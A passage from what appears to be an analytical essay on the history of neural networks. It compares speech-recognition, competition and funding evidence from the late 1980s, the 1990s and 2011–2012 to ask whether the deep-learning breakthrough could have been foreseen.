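But "a third" slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the 27.4% system did not adapt to speakers. The group's follow-up in December 2011, Seide, Li and colleagues' *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, allows a fairer comparison on another test set. Without adaptation, the error rate was 23.6% for the Gaussian system and 17.1% for a deep network, a relative cut of 28%. With adaptation, the rates were 20.4% and 16.4%, a cut of 20%. The group had just learned that 36 of the 40 speakers in this set appeared in the training data, but the set that gave 27.4% and 18.5% had no such overlap.

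A gain of a fifth over a carefully adapted system was still large for speech recognition. The table shows these results alongside others that the four groups reported jointly in 2012.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian system's error | Network's error | Cut in errors | In print by the end of 2011? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (phones) | About 5 | 24.4% (best earlier method of any kind) | 23.0% | 6% | Yes |
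| Bing voice search (whole queries) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | Yes |
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% | Yes |
| IBM, broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | Not counted |
| Google, YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% | Not counted |
| Google, voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more data) | 12.3% | 23% | Not counted |

The joint paper is dated November 2012, after the ImageNet contest. Some of the Google and IBM results may have circulated earlier, but the safest assumption is that a forecaster would not have known them, even by the later cut-off of 1 September.

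These results confirm that the method worked outside Microsoft, but they also suggest that Switchboard was an unusually good case. The IBM and YouTube baselines both adapted to speakers, and the networks beat them by only 7% and 9%. It would have been too optimistic to expect every recogniser's errors to fall by a third at once.

The gains continued, though. By 2013, Seide reported a cut in errors of more than 40% on Switchboard in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. In *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Sercu and colleagues (2016) reached an error rate of 6.9% on a test where Microsoft's 2011 network had scored 16.1%. Better language models accounted for part of the improvement.

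### The 1990s recognisers

Almost everything in this design was about twenty years old. In the late 1980s Hervé Bourlard and a colleague proved that a network trained to classify its inputs also estimates the probability of each class. Bourlard, Nelson Morgan, Steve Renals and others then used networks to score the states of hidden Markov models, dividing each state's estimated probability by how common the state is, as in this design. Speech researchers call such systems hybrids.

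In *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (1994), Renals, Morgan and colleagues tested a hybrid on Resource Management, a standard task with a 991-word vocabulary, and concluded that the network improved a state-of-the-art recogniser. The evidence was thinner at the end of 1991. The group had shown that networks could do the scoring, but the improvement it announced in March 1992, in *Connectionist probability estimation in the DECIPHER speech recognition system*, was over a simpler recogniser that ignored each phone's neighbours.

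Tony Robinson at Cambridge used a recurrent network, which feeds some of its output back in at the next frame and so keeps a record of what came before. By March 1992 a version ran in real time on a workstation with an added signal-processing board, as Robinson reported in *A Real-Time Recurrent Error Propagation Network Word Recognition System*. It grew into a system called ABBOT. *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system* (Hochberg, Renals and colleagues, 1994) describes ABBOT's entry in the US government's official Wall Street Journal tests of November 1993. Three years later, Cook, Kershaw and colleagues worked on transcribing broadcast news in *Transcription of Broadcast Television and Radio News*.

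These systems were good but not clearly better than their rivals. In the TIMIT results that Mohamed and colleagues compiled, an older recurrent network has a phone error rate of 26.1%, compared with 27.3% for a standard hidden Markov model, a relative reduction of about 4%. Dahl and colleagues write that hybrids which took account of neighbouring phones beat Gaussian systems on some tasks, but only by small amounts. *Context-Dependent Connectionist Probability Estimation in a Hybrid HMM-Neural Net Speech Recognition System* (Franco and colleagues, 1994) reports 20% fewer word errors when a simple grammar limited the possible sentences and 11% fewer when it did not, but these large gains were over an earlier hybrid, not over Gaussian mixtures. As late as 1998, the hybrid from Robinson's group still did clearly worse on broadcast news than the best Gaussian systems.

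Laboratories would have been reluctant to switch even to a somewhat better hybrid. Their tools for adapting to new speakers and noisy rooms worked on Gaussian mixtures and had no good equivalent for networks. Gaussian training was also easy to spread over many computers, because each machine can process its share of the recordings and the system can then add up the totals. A network normally changes its weights after every small batch, so each step has to wait for the one before. As speech collections grew, a laboratory with many computers could train Gaussians on all the data but could not do the same with networks.

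Triphones were the other difficulty. Researchers assumed that a network could not tell thousands of states apart, so they split the problem in two:

P(phone and neighbours | sound) = P(phone | sound) × P(neighbours | phone, sound)

One network estimated the first factor and others estimated the second. This factorization is mathematically correct, but it kept the hybrids from using the triphone states that Gaussian researchers had spent years refining. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) say in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, a short account of the Switchboard work, that the old assumption about thousands of states was wrong.

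Around 1999 many groups began using a neural network's output as extra input to an ordinary Gaussian recogniser, so networks never fell out of use in speech recognition. By 2011 many of the best systems used them in a supporting role.

### Wins outside speech

The most famous demonstration of the late 1980s was NETtalk, a network with about 300 units and more than 10,000 connections that learned to pronounce written English. Popular Science's *From the archives* reprints a February 1989 report in which the biophysicist Terrence Sejnowski plays a recording of it to a packed lecture hall. The network babbles at first, then produces recognisable words, and the audience applauds. After training on 1,000 words, it built a 20,000-word pronouncing dictionary within a week.

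The report does not compare NETtalk with existing methods, although commercial machines that read text aloud using hand-written rules were already on sale. Lecture audiences found it exciting to watch a machine learn, but they did not find out whether it pronounced words better than the rules did. NETtalk was evidence that a small network could learn a messy task, which is a much weaker claim than that networks would soon replace existing methods.

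ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University from 1989, learned to steer a van from camera images taken while a person drove. Here too, no common course or score existed to rank it against other groups' vehicles, which followed roads with hand-designed vision programs. ALVINN also learned one kind of road at a time, so its success was weak evidence about whether its method could recognise thousands of kinds of object.

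TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, is harder to dismiss because it clearly beat established methods in a game with an objective score, and did so before the 1996 cut-off. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had a network play against itself, adjusting its estimate of each position towards its estimate of the next one. By the mid-1990s it played better than any earlier backgammon program and nearly as well as the best human players. But attempts to repeat this in chess and Go did much less well. Dice expose a backgammon player to a great variety of positions, which makes learning from self-play easier, and a network can evaluate a backgammon position fairly well without looking many moves ahead. A network could evidently win outright in one field for reasons specific to that field.

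DARPA also ran evaluations of neural networks in speech recognition, target recognition and sonar during its eight-year programme. Alspector and Dietterich write that these "showed clear superiority", but they do not say over what, by how much or in which year. Alspector worked on neural network hardware in that period. Their claim about speech is hard to reconcile with Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, who write that the networks of those years could not significantly outperform Gaussian mixtures. Both claims could be true if DARPA's evaluations used small tasks or weaker baselines. Without figures, the quoted phrase is weak evidence of superiority, but it shows what an enthusiast might have believed in 1996.

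In the years before AlexNet, the best results outside speech scoring and vision came from language, notably from Tomáš Mikolov's recurrent networks for predicting the next word. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues combined several of these networks in *Recurrent neural network based language model* (2010) and roughly halved perplexity, a measure of how many words the model is in effect choosing between. The networks also cut a recogniser's word errors on Wall Street Journal speech by about 18%. Gains were smaller where the older model had trained on more text. In *Recurrent Neural Network based Language Modeling in Meeting Recognition* (2011), Kombrink, Mikolov and colleagues lowered the word error rate of a full meeting recogniser by a little over one percentage point, and by more when both kinds of model had trained on the same text.

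Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, then at NEC's American laboratory, published a network in 2008 that performed several language tasks at once, such as labelling parts of speech and finding names. In a fuller 2011 paper, they reported scores about level with the best existing systems on most of these tasks and below them on the hardest, working out who did what to whom. The results were impressive because the network used almost no hand-designed features, but they were not yet a win.

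### Which differences were real?

Strong baselines do not separate the two periods, because networks competed with good systems in both. In 1994 Renals and his colleagues were already improving a leading recogniser with networks. The baselines of 2011 were harder to beat in absolute terms, because speech researchers had spent most of the previous two decades finding better ways to fit Gaussian mixtures, as Yu, Hinton and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Section on Deep Learning*.

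Testing on large standard tasks doesn't separate the later wins from those of the 1990s either. If anything, the 1990s tests were stricter. ABBOT entered official evaluations, where all entrants transcribed the same new recordings, while Microsoft ran its own test on Switchboard recordings that had been public for years.

Replication by other laboratories was weaker in 2011 than in 1996, though it now seems an obvious difference between the two periods. By 1996 groups in Berkeley and Cambridge had built their own hybrids, and *Connected digit recognition using connectionist probability estimators and mixture-Gaussian densities* (Lubensky, Asadi and Naik, 1994) had combined networks with Gaussian mixtures for telephone services. At the end of 2011 the main results came from Toronto and Microsoft, which shared people. Seide's team in Beijing was separate from the voice search team, but both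 belonged to Microsoft and Dong Yu worked on both projects. Most readers saw independent confirmation from Google and IBM only in the joint paper.

By the later cut-off, interest in deep learning had spread. The speaker in a 2012 talk recorded by SuperLectures mentions tens of deep learning papers at that year's Interspeech, the main speech conference. The conference opened in September, but the researchers must have done the work months earlier.

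The size of the gain is the clearest difference. It was around 4% for the older recurrent network on TIMIT and 6% for the new network in 2009, so the early evidence in the third rise looked just like the evidence in the second. The gain then rose to 16% and 33% on harder tasks with more data. This pattern is more informative than any single figure, because a method that only suits small, tidy problems should do worse on larger, messier ones. The comparison is rough, since the three tasks counted errors differently and the Switchboard baseline did not adapt to speakers, but even a 20% gain on Switchboard would be several times the gain on TIMIT.

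Switching to neural networks had also become much easier. The 2011 network predicted the Gaussian system's triphone states, so a laboratory could train its usual recogniser, use it to label every frame with a state, train a network on those labels and replace the Gaussian mixtures with the network. It could keep its dictionary, language model and search, and remove a fifth or more of its errors. In the 1990s, a laboratory had to abandon many of its tools for a gain of a few per cent.

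A careful reader could have noticed this at the time. In April 2011, Dahl and colleagues listed the weaknesses of the older hybrids, including small gains and failure to use techniques developed for Gaussian systems. By August the Switchboard result had dealt with both. Training was still hard to spread across many computers, and methods for adapting networks to speakers were immature.

### Would a win in speech carry over to vision?

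Some researchers thought speech and object recognition were alike before there was any result to explain. The organisers of a June 2009 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, treated object recognition, speech and language as examples of one task: learning high-level descriptions from raw data. One organiser worked for NEC, whose team won the first ImageNet contest in 2010 with hand-designed features. Ideas also moved between the fields. In *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (2010), Dahl and colleagues took a model first developed for photographs and used it to reach a phone error rate of 20.5% on TIMIT, the best published at that point.

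The voice search paper gives a theoretical reason to expect a connection. Dahl and his co-authors suspected that in both sight and hearing, a few underlying causes combine to produce widely varying signals. A mixture of Gaussians divides the space of possible inputs into regions and learns each one more or less separately, so it may need an enormous number of examples. The paper adds that a similar objection applies to support vector machines with curved boundaries. But Dahl's team says nobody knew how far the argument applied to speech. Vision teams such as Oxford's used flat boundaries, so the objection to curved ones did not apply to them.

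The most useful evidence was in Seide's follow-up paper of December 2011. Speech researchers had devised many ways of cleaning up the input before passing it to the Gaussian mixtures. One stretches or squeezes the frequencies to compensate for the length of the speaker's vocal tract. It cut the Gaussian system's errors by 9% but the deep network's by only 2%. Another, which compresses the input into fewer numbers, cut the Gaussian system's errors by 8% and did not help the deep network. The network had apparently learned to do most of this processing itself.

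Vision systems also depended on hand-designed preparation, such as SIFT and Fisher vectors. If deep networks had made similar preparation largely unnecessary for sound, they might do the same for images. That is a better reason to expect a win in vision than the fact that both fields deal with perception, because it is based on what the networks did better.

The Switchboard network also resembled AlexNet in scale. It had 45 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and sorted its inputs into 9,304 classes, compared with AlexNet's 1,000. Both networks were trained on graphics cards. Pretraining improved the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers, so somebody who followed speech research closely in 2011 could have begun to doubt that pretraining was essential.

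There were also good reasons to doubt that success in speech would carry over to vision. At 100 frames a second, 309 hours of speech contain about 111 million frames, and the existing recogniser had labelled all of them automatically. ImageNet's contest set had only 1.2 million labelled images, so a method that needed a hundred million examples would have failed on it. The speech network also relied on a hidden Markov model to handle timing, and vision had no comparable model to handle variation in the size and position of objects. Convolutional networks were the obvious way to handle that variation, but Microsoft's speech network was fully connected, so its success did not test them.

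On balance, the speech results made a win in vision more likely but didn't show when it would come. They were much better evidence than TD-Gammon had been, because speech recognisers and image classifiers both have to cope with variation that is irrelevant to the answer, such as noise and accents in speech.

### Coding the three cases

A win on a standard test in another field is enough to meet the definition. TD-Gammon meets it for 1996, and the speech hybrids probably do too. At the end of 1991, NETtalk and ALVINN had not been tried on a standard test, and the hybrids had just begun to work. The dates of DARPA's evaluations are unknown.

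| Measure | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best established method on a standard test in another field | Unclear | Present | Present |
| Cut errors by at least 10% on a large public speech task, compared with the best Gaussian system of the same kind | Probably absent | Probably absent | Present |
| Rival laboratories had repeated a large gain | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
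| **Signal as defined** | **Unclear** | **Present** | **Present** |

As defined, the signal was present in at least one false dawn. Its likelihood ratio is 1.3 if it was absent in 1991 and 0.9 if it was present, so it is nearly useless either way.

The stricter version in the second row has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 10% to 23%. Its 10% threshold was picked after the event, which is a weakness, but any threshold from about 5% to 20% appears to give the same coding. There was also a reason to require a large gain before the cut-off date, because Dahl and his co-authors had already named small gains as a failing of the earlier hybrids. DARPA's missing figures could still overturn this result. An early win in speech is also partly the start of the outcome it is meant to predict.

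## Did competition results give advance notice?

Microsoft's researchers tested their own speech network in 2011 and chose which systems to compare it with. In an open contest, outsiders choose the task, hide the test answers and score every entry the same way. Neural networks won several such contests in the three years before AlexNet, some by large margins. But they had also won contests in the early 1990s, including one in which a network read digits as accurately as a person.

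In the table, "best rival" means the best entry that used a different kind of method from the winner's, unless otherwise noted in the cell. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Year | Task | Training data | Winning method | Winner's error | Best rival's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Handwritten digits (NIST) | Over 300,000 characters supplied | Neural network | 1.56% | 3.16% | 1.57% |
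| 1992 | Handwritten capitals (NIST) | As above | Polynomial classifier | 3.74% | 4.91% (network) | – |
| 1992 | Laser pulses (Santa Fe) | 1,000 points | Neural network | 2.7% of variance | About 8% | – |
| 1993 | A building's energy use | Hourly readings | Neural network | – | – | – |
| 1998 | Broadcast news speech (US government) | 142 hours of speech | Gaussian mixtures | – | About 30% more errors (network) | – |
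| 1998 | Signal from a simulated circuit (Leuven) | 2,000 points | Matching with similar past stretches | – | – | – |
| 2003 | Five mixed datasets (NIPS) | 100 to 6,000 examples each | Neural networks | About 7% | About 9% | – |
| 2005–2011 | Objects in photographs (PASCAL VOC) | Thousands of photographs | Hand-designed features | – | No leading network entry | – |
| 2009 | Arabic place names (ICDAR) | About 32,000 words | Neural network | About 7% | About 11% (runner-up) | – |
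| 2010 | ImageNet | 1.2 million photographs | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | 54.4% (a related layered model) | About 5%, measured later |
| 2011 | ImageNet | 1.2 million photographs | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | No network entered | About 5%, measured later |
| 2011 | Transfer learning, five datasets | Mostly unlabelled | Neural networks | – | – | – |
| 2011 | Traffic signs (IJCNN) | 39,209 images | Neural networks | 0.54% | 3.86% | 1.16% |
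| 2011 | Chinese characters (ICDAR) | Roughly a million images | Neural networks | 7.8% | About 7% (later, outside the contest) | About 4%, measured later |
| 2012 | Brain tissue (ISBI) | 30 image slices | Neural networks | 4.8% | 6.5% | 2.7% |

The list probably overstates how well neural networks did in both periods, because the people who wrote their history had more reason to remember wins than losses, and nobody else had much reason to remember the losses either.

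### A network that read digits as well as a person

By 1990 the US Census Bureau had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting. It asked NIST, the standards institute, to find out how well they could do it. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) reports that 26 organisations tested more than 45 systems. Each organisation received over 300,000 labelled characters, mostly for training, and later a disc of about 85,000 unlabelled ones. They ran the tests at their own sites, without supervision, and sent their answers to NIST for scoring.

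OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company, won on digits. Its program passed each image through hand-coded filters and gave the results to a neural network, which got 1.56% of the digits wrong. A person who classified the first 10,000 digits, at about two a second, got 1.57% wrong. The best system without a neural network, from AT&T, compared each digit with stored examples, allowing for small shifts and distortions, and got 3.16% wrong. AT&T also entered a five-layer network with shared weights, much like LeCun's convolutional networks. This entry got 3.67% wrong.

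This was a weaker early warning than it looks, because some of the winner's lead came from better data, and outsiders couldn't tell how much. OCR Systems had trained its network on a very large private collection, and the supplied training set was a poor match for the test. Census workers had written the training characters, while the test characters came from high school students, who wrote many more European-style crossed sevens. Kodak cut its error from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding crossed sevens to the training set. After the conference, the German company AEG cut its error from 3.4% to 2.9% by using its own data.

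The winning network's confidence scores were also worse than chance at identifying its errors. A practical system passes doubtful characters to a person, so the organisers measured each system's error on the characters with its highest confidence scores. Setting aside the half of the digits with the lowest scores reduced the error on the rest from 4.1% to 0.03% for AT&T's committee of three networks, but raised it from 1.56% to 2.62% for the winner.

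AEG's polynomial classifier, a statistical method, did better than every network on letters. Its lead on capitals was fairly clear, but its lead on small letters (12.7% error against 13.7%) was within the normal variation between parts of the test.

In the institute's own analysis, *Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems*, Wilson (1992) compared 11 of the systems and concluded that neural networks "have not yet demonstrated a clear superiority" over statistical methods. But the 11 did not include the winner on digits, AEG's classifier or AT&T's system of stored examples, so the conclusion describes the middle of the field better than the top. The conference report stated more bluntly that "good people can make almost anything work." For example, NIST's staff made a few simple changes to one of their systems after the conference and reduced its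 digit error from 7.7% to 5.0%. A gap of that size between two entries could easily reflect the skill of the teams rather than the merit of their methods.

### Winning at forecasting

The Santa Fe Institute's time-series competition had a similar purpose. Neil Gershenfeld and Andreas Weigend (1993) explain that they organised it because new methods such as neural networks gave unreliable results that were hard to compare with those from older methods. In its best-known task, entrants received 1,000 measurements of a laser's fluctuating brightness and had to predict the next 100, without knowing what the numbers measured.

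Eric Wan of Stanford won that task with a network that had a short memory built into every connection. An ordinary connection multiplies only the current value by a weight. Wan's also multiplied several earlier values by separate weights and added up the results, so each unit responded to recent inputs as well as the current one. *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines* (Wan, 1994) describes training the network to predict one step ahead from true values. To forecast further, Wan fed each prediction back in as the next input, which lets small errors build up. He therefore replaced the last 25 predictions with smoothed values before submitting, which cut the squared error over all 100 steps from 5.5% of the variance to 2.7%. Over the first 50 steps, the error was 0.6%.

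The best rival to Wan's neural network fitted simple local models to similar stretches of the past and had an error of about 8%. Several other neural networks finished near the bottom. Wan's entry showed that a neural network could beat the other methods, but the spread in the networks' results suggested that Wan's skill mattered at least as much as the general method.

David MacKay won a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use with a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the data instead of relying on one set. Ten years later, Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won the NIPS feature-selection challenge, also with Bayesian neural networks. Entrants had to classify examples described by as many as 100,000 measurements, many of them irrelevant. The winning networks made about a quarter fewer errors than the best other method.

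The 2003 result is evidence against treating contest wins as advance notice. Neural networks beat support vector machines in a carefully run contest when support vector machines were at the height of their popularity, but hardly anyone switched. A forecaster who predicted a breakthrough after every win would have done so in 1992, 1993 and 2003, long before it happened.

### The wins of 2009 to 2012

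The later wins came from three rather different kinds of neural network. Alex Graves, who had worked at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA and in Munich, won three handwriting contests at the 2009 ICDAR conference, in French, Arabic and Farsi. He used recurrent networks, the kind Robinson had used for speech in the 1990s.

Yoshua Bengio's Montreal laboratory won the second phase of the 2011 transfer-learning challenge with pretrained networks. The task was to learn useful features from mostly unlabelled data, and the organisers judged the features by how well a simple classifier performed using them and only a few labelled examples. In the first phase, which allowed no labels from related tasks, the winner used a kernel method, a relative of the support vector machine. Even the second-phase win was evidence for pretraining, which AlexNet did not need.

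IDSIA's other winning entries were much closer to AlexNet. Dan Cireşan's group there entered convolutional networks like those it had already trained on graphics cards, and averaged the outputs of several. In August 2011 a committee of 25 such networks won the German traffic-sign contest at IJCNN, a neural network conference. The committee got about 68 of the 12,630 test images wrong, across 43 kinds of sign. An average person got about 147 wrong, and the best entry without a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), got 488 wrong.

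The runner-up among the machines was also a convolutional network, from LeCun's laboratory at New York University, with an error of 1.7%. This matters more than another IDSIA win would have, because a separate group built its own network and also beat every other kind of method by a wide margin.

The group won the Chinese character contest a month later with an error rate of 7.8%, but a conventional classifier later did slightly better on the same kind of test. In the spring of 2012 the group won a contest to trace the boundaries of nerve cells in microscope images of brain tissue. Its networks made 26% fewer errors than the runner-up on a measure of whether pixels were assigned to the right cell, though a second human expert did better than the networks.

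These wins showed that one method worked on quite different images. The group changed the size of the network and how it prepared the images, but did not have to invent new features for signs, characters and cell membranes. Hand-designed systems usually needed much more work to adapt to a new task like these.

### What was winning in mainstream vision

The results of the main vision contests looked different at the end of 2011. NEC and its partners won the first ImageNet contest in 2010 with a system that used two hand-designed descriptions of each patch of an image. One was SIFT, and the other was local binary patterns, which record whether each neighbouring pixel is brighter than the one in the middle. The system then compared each patch with a learned catalogue of typical patches. One version described the patch as a mixture of the few nearest entries, and another also recorded how it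 differed from them. The system combined the results over the image and passed them to a support vector machine, which the team trained on a few images at a time because the full set was so large.

Xerox, the 2010 runner-up, won in 2011 with Fisher vectors, the long lists of numbers that Oxford also used in 2012. Memory was a serious obstacle because one list for each training image would fill roughly 650 gigabytes, at about 135,000 numbers per list and four bytes per number. Xerox's team cut each list into short pieces and replaced each piece with the index of its closest match in a small table of typical pieces. This lost a little detail but saved enough memory to train a separate support vector machine for each of the 1,000 categories.

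The winning error improved by only 2.4 percentage points between the two contests, and the number of teams fell from 11 to four. Fei-Fei Li later wrote in a memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, that "well-worn algorithms had exhibited only incremental gains". But the scores of individual teams, which Russakovsky and colleagues list, look much healthier:

| Team | 2010 error | 2011 error | 2012 error |
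|---|---|---|---|
| NEC and partners | 28.2% | Did not enter | Did not enter |
| Xerox and partners | 33.6% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6% | 36.0% | 26.2% |
| National Institute of Informatics, Japan | 74.2% | 50.5% | Did not enter |
| University of Amsterdam | Did not enter | 31.0% | 29.6% |

All three teams that returned in 2011 had cut their errors by between 19% and 32%. Some of this improvement came from weaker teams catching up, and the organisers had changed some categories, but a reader of these scores had little reason to think that hand-designed features could not improve further. The 2012 scores, with four teams between 26% and 30%, do suggest a limit, but they did not exist at the end of 2011.

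The 2010 entry most like a deep network did badly. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology entered Hminmax, which, judging by its name and the team's members, appears to be a version of HMAX, a layered model of how the brain sees. Like a convolutional network, HMAX alternates filters with steps that keep the strongest response, but it does not train its filters by backpropagation. One of the team, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, had been Hinton's student. The entry came fifth with an error of 54.4%, nearly twice the winner's. Someone in 2011 could reasonably have taken this as a bad sign for layered networks on ImageNet, although it was weak evidence about networks trained the way AlexNet was.

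The results of PASCAL VOC, the leading vision contest before ImageNet, were just as discouraging. Systems had to recognise and locate objects from 20 categories, including people, cars, cats and bottles, which were often small or partly hidden. Systems using hand-designed features led both tasks every year. The most influential detector slid a template of an object's outline across the picture, along with smaller templates for parts such as wheels. It allowed the parts to shift slightly from their usual positions, with a lower score, which helped it handle different poses.

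Neural networks' absence from the top of PASCAL VOC is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The contest supplied only thousands of training photographs, and AlexNet had trouble avoiding memorisation even with 1.2 million. ImageNet was the fairer test, but according to Understanding AI, Hinton's team was the first to enter it with a deep neural network, in 2012, so deep networks had no earlier losses there.

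### Was it reasonable to ignore the small-image wins?

Vision researchers who knew about the traffic-sign result had good reason to discount it. The images were small crops with the sign already in the middle, so the system did not have to find it. Signs are also flat, and signs of one kind look alike by design. An ImageNet system, by contrast, has to recognise a leopard that may be lying in grass, half behind a tree or facing away, without being given its location.

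This objection also partly applies to the brain-tissue contest. The pictures were larger, but the network used a small square around each pixel to classify that pixel as membrane or not. It was still classifying small, centred images, although there were a great many of them.

The number of categories was a weaker objection. The traffic sign contest had only 43, but the Chinese character contest had 3,755, nearly four times as many as ImageNet's contest, and about as many training images as ImageNet's. A convolutional network could evidently handle that many categories, at least when the images were dark strokes on a plain background.

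Most of the results also appeared at conferences on neural networks, documents or medical imaging, which few vision researchers attended. That helps explain why they went unnoticed, but it was no reason to doubt them, since hidden test answers are an equally good check at any conference. The explanation is weak by the later cut-off date, because in June 2012 Cireşan's group presented its work on signs, characters and small photographs at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference.

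The sceptics' best argument was that neural networks had been good at small, neatly cropped images since the late 1980s, but attempts to move from digits to larger pictures had gone badly. Another win on small images was therefore likely whether or not a breakthrough was close. By Bayes' rule, even an impressive win of that kind should barely change a forecaster's estimate.

I think it would have been a mistake to ignore these contests, though it was reasonable not to predict a revolution from them. The traffic-sign result in particular justified trying a large convolutional network on ImageNet, since the data was free and a suitable pair of graphics cards was cheap for a research laboratory. Even a researcher who thought the attempt would probably fail could have found it worth a few weeks.

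### Did the margins grow?

In speech recognition, the size of the improvement separated 2011 from the 1990s. Contest margins don't do this nearly as well.

| Contest won by neural networks | Errors cut, compared with the best other method |
|---|---|
| Digits, 1992 | 51% |
| Laser pulses, 1992 | About 65% (squared error) |
| Five mixed datasets, 2003 | About 25% |
| Traffic signs, 2011 | 86% |
| Chinese characters, 2011 | None, counting the later conventional result |
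| Brain tissue, 2012 | 26% |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 37% |

The measures differ, and OCR Systems' private data inflated its 1992 lead, but the early margins still overlap completely with the later ones. AlexNet cut the error rate by 37%, less than the reductions on digits and traffic signs. Its result changed the field because it came on large, cluttered photographs, against methods that strong laboratories had been refining for years. The traffic-sign networks had not faced that competition, as neither Xerox nor Oxford was among the leading entrants.

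Matching human performance doesn't separate the breakthrough from the earlier false dawns either. OCR Systems' network matched people at recognizing digits in 1992, and IDSIA's matched them at recognizing traffic signs in 2011.

### Coding the contests

A single win is enough to count, so the dates matter. The NIST conference met in May 1992, and the Santa Fe organisers judged their entries the same year. Both fall just after the cut-off for the late-1980s revival, so they count only towards the 1990s. There may have been earlier wins, perhaps in the US Defense Department's evaluations, but their dates and scores are missing.

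| Measure | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 | 1 September 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a person in an image contest | Probably absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Won a contest on large, varied photographs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| One design won contests on clearly different kinds of image | Probably absent | Probably absent | Unclear | Present |
| **Signal as defined** | **Probably absent** | **Present** | **Present** | **Present** |

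The competition signal was present in one false dawn, so its likelihood ratio is 1.3, the same as for cheaper computing and larger datasets. An overlooked win before 1992 would lower the ratio to 0.9. The ratio is the same whether or not the last eight months before AlexNet are counted.

One design's success on different kinds of image is the only measure here that might separate the breakthrough from the earlier false dawns. It is unclear whether any design had achieved this by the end of 2011, because traffic signs and Chinese characters are both symbols that people designed to be easy to tell apart. The brain-tissue win a few months later showed that one had. This measure would nominally have a ratio of 2.7 at the September cut-off, but the ratio should be lower because the idea of looking for it came from knowing which design won.

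## Did company hiring and research funding tell the periods apart?

A company that hires people to work on a method is risking its own money, so its hiring might be better evidence than a contest win. The National Research Council's committee recommended tracking commitments like these. A forecaster who followed that advice would have seen stronger signs of a breakthrough in 1988 than in 2011.

### The rush of the late 1980s

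Neural networks were drawing crowds within about a year of the 1986 backpropagation paper. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) gives the two 1987 attendance figures below.

| Meeting | People attending |
|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, 1985 | 60 |
| Snowbird, Utah, April 1986 | 160 |
| San Diego, June 1987 | About 2,000 (1,500 by another count) |
| Denver, November 1987 | About 750 |
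| San Diego, July 1988 | 2,200 |

Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, at MIT's business school, used a database of 2,740 abstracts to estimate that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In their 1990 survey of 700 researchers, three-quarters had entered the field since 1984, and over half had come from electrical engineering or the physical sciences. Researchers who could enter the field that quickly could presumably leave it just as quickly.

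Business interest grew too. Popular Science reported that more than 100 companies, including IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments, NEC and Fujitsu, were working on neural networks by early 1989. Johnson's *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S* described dozens of small companies competing for investors' money. By December 1990 there were roughly 300 vendors worldwide.

Many of these vendors sold tools for experimenting with neural networks. Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer (HNC), of San Diego, sold circuit boards that plugged into an ordinary computer and simulated a network. Nestor, a Rhode Island company, sold simulation software, though it had also built networks for particular jobs, such as checking signatures, reading the numbers on cheques and screening mortgage applications. Someone who bought a simulator in 1989 was curious about neural networks but might never find a use for one.

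The enthusiasm inside large companies was often unofficial. Bernard Widrow, the Stanford engineer who directed the DARPA study, wrote that employees of many companies had formed groups to discuss neural networks at lunch and after hours, "not as a part of company business". Universities had similar groups, and Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that courses at Caltech and elsewhere were turning graduate students away. Many able people thought neural networks were worth their time, but their interest isn't evidence that any company had found the networks better than what it already used.

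Widrow worried about the publicity. He thought the field attracted hype because its researchers talked about modelling the brain and building machines like it, and he complained that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over sound work. He was one of the field's most prominent supporters, so this is a fairly strong sign that informed people in 1988 could tell the field was getting more attention than its results justified.

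### DARPA's $400 million

The most famous sum from this period, $400 million, was a recommendation that DARPA did not adopt. In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, a DARPA manager, asked for short papers on possible neural network research and received almost 300. The agency then commissioned the Lincoln Laboratory study, whose panels heard roughly 250 presentations in five months. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that these questions came up throughout the study.

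The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, which newspapers and magazines rounded to $400 million or more. Widrow had reportedly wanted to ask for five times as much. At the 1988 San Diego conference, Lupo reportedly called the technology "more important than the atom bomb".

DARPA's managers were more cautious, partly because the agency had already spent some $500 million on artificial intelligence over ten years. In November 1988 the Pentagon announced that DARPA would spend $33 million over 17 months and then decide whether to continue, according to *The Nation* in the Los Angeles Times (1988). By 1989 the plan was to spread the same sum over 28 months. This reduced planned spending from about $23 million a year to about $14 million, compared with almost $50 million a year in the proposal.

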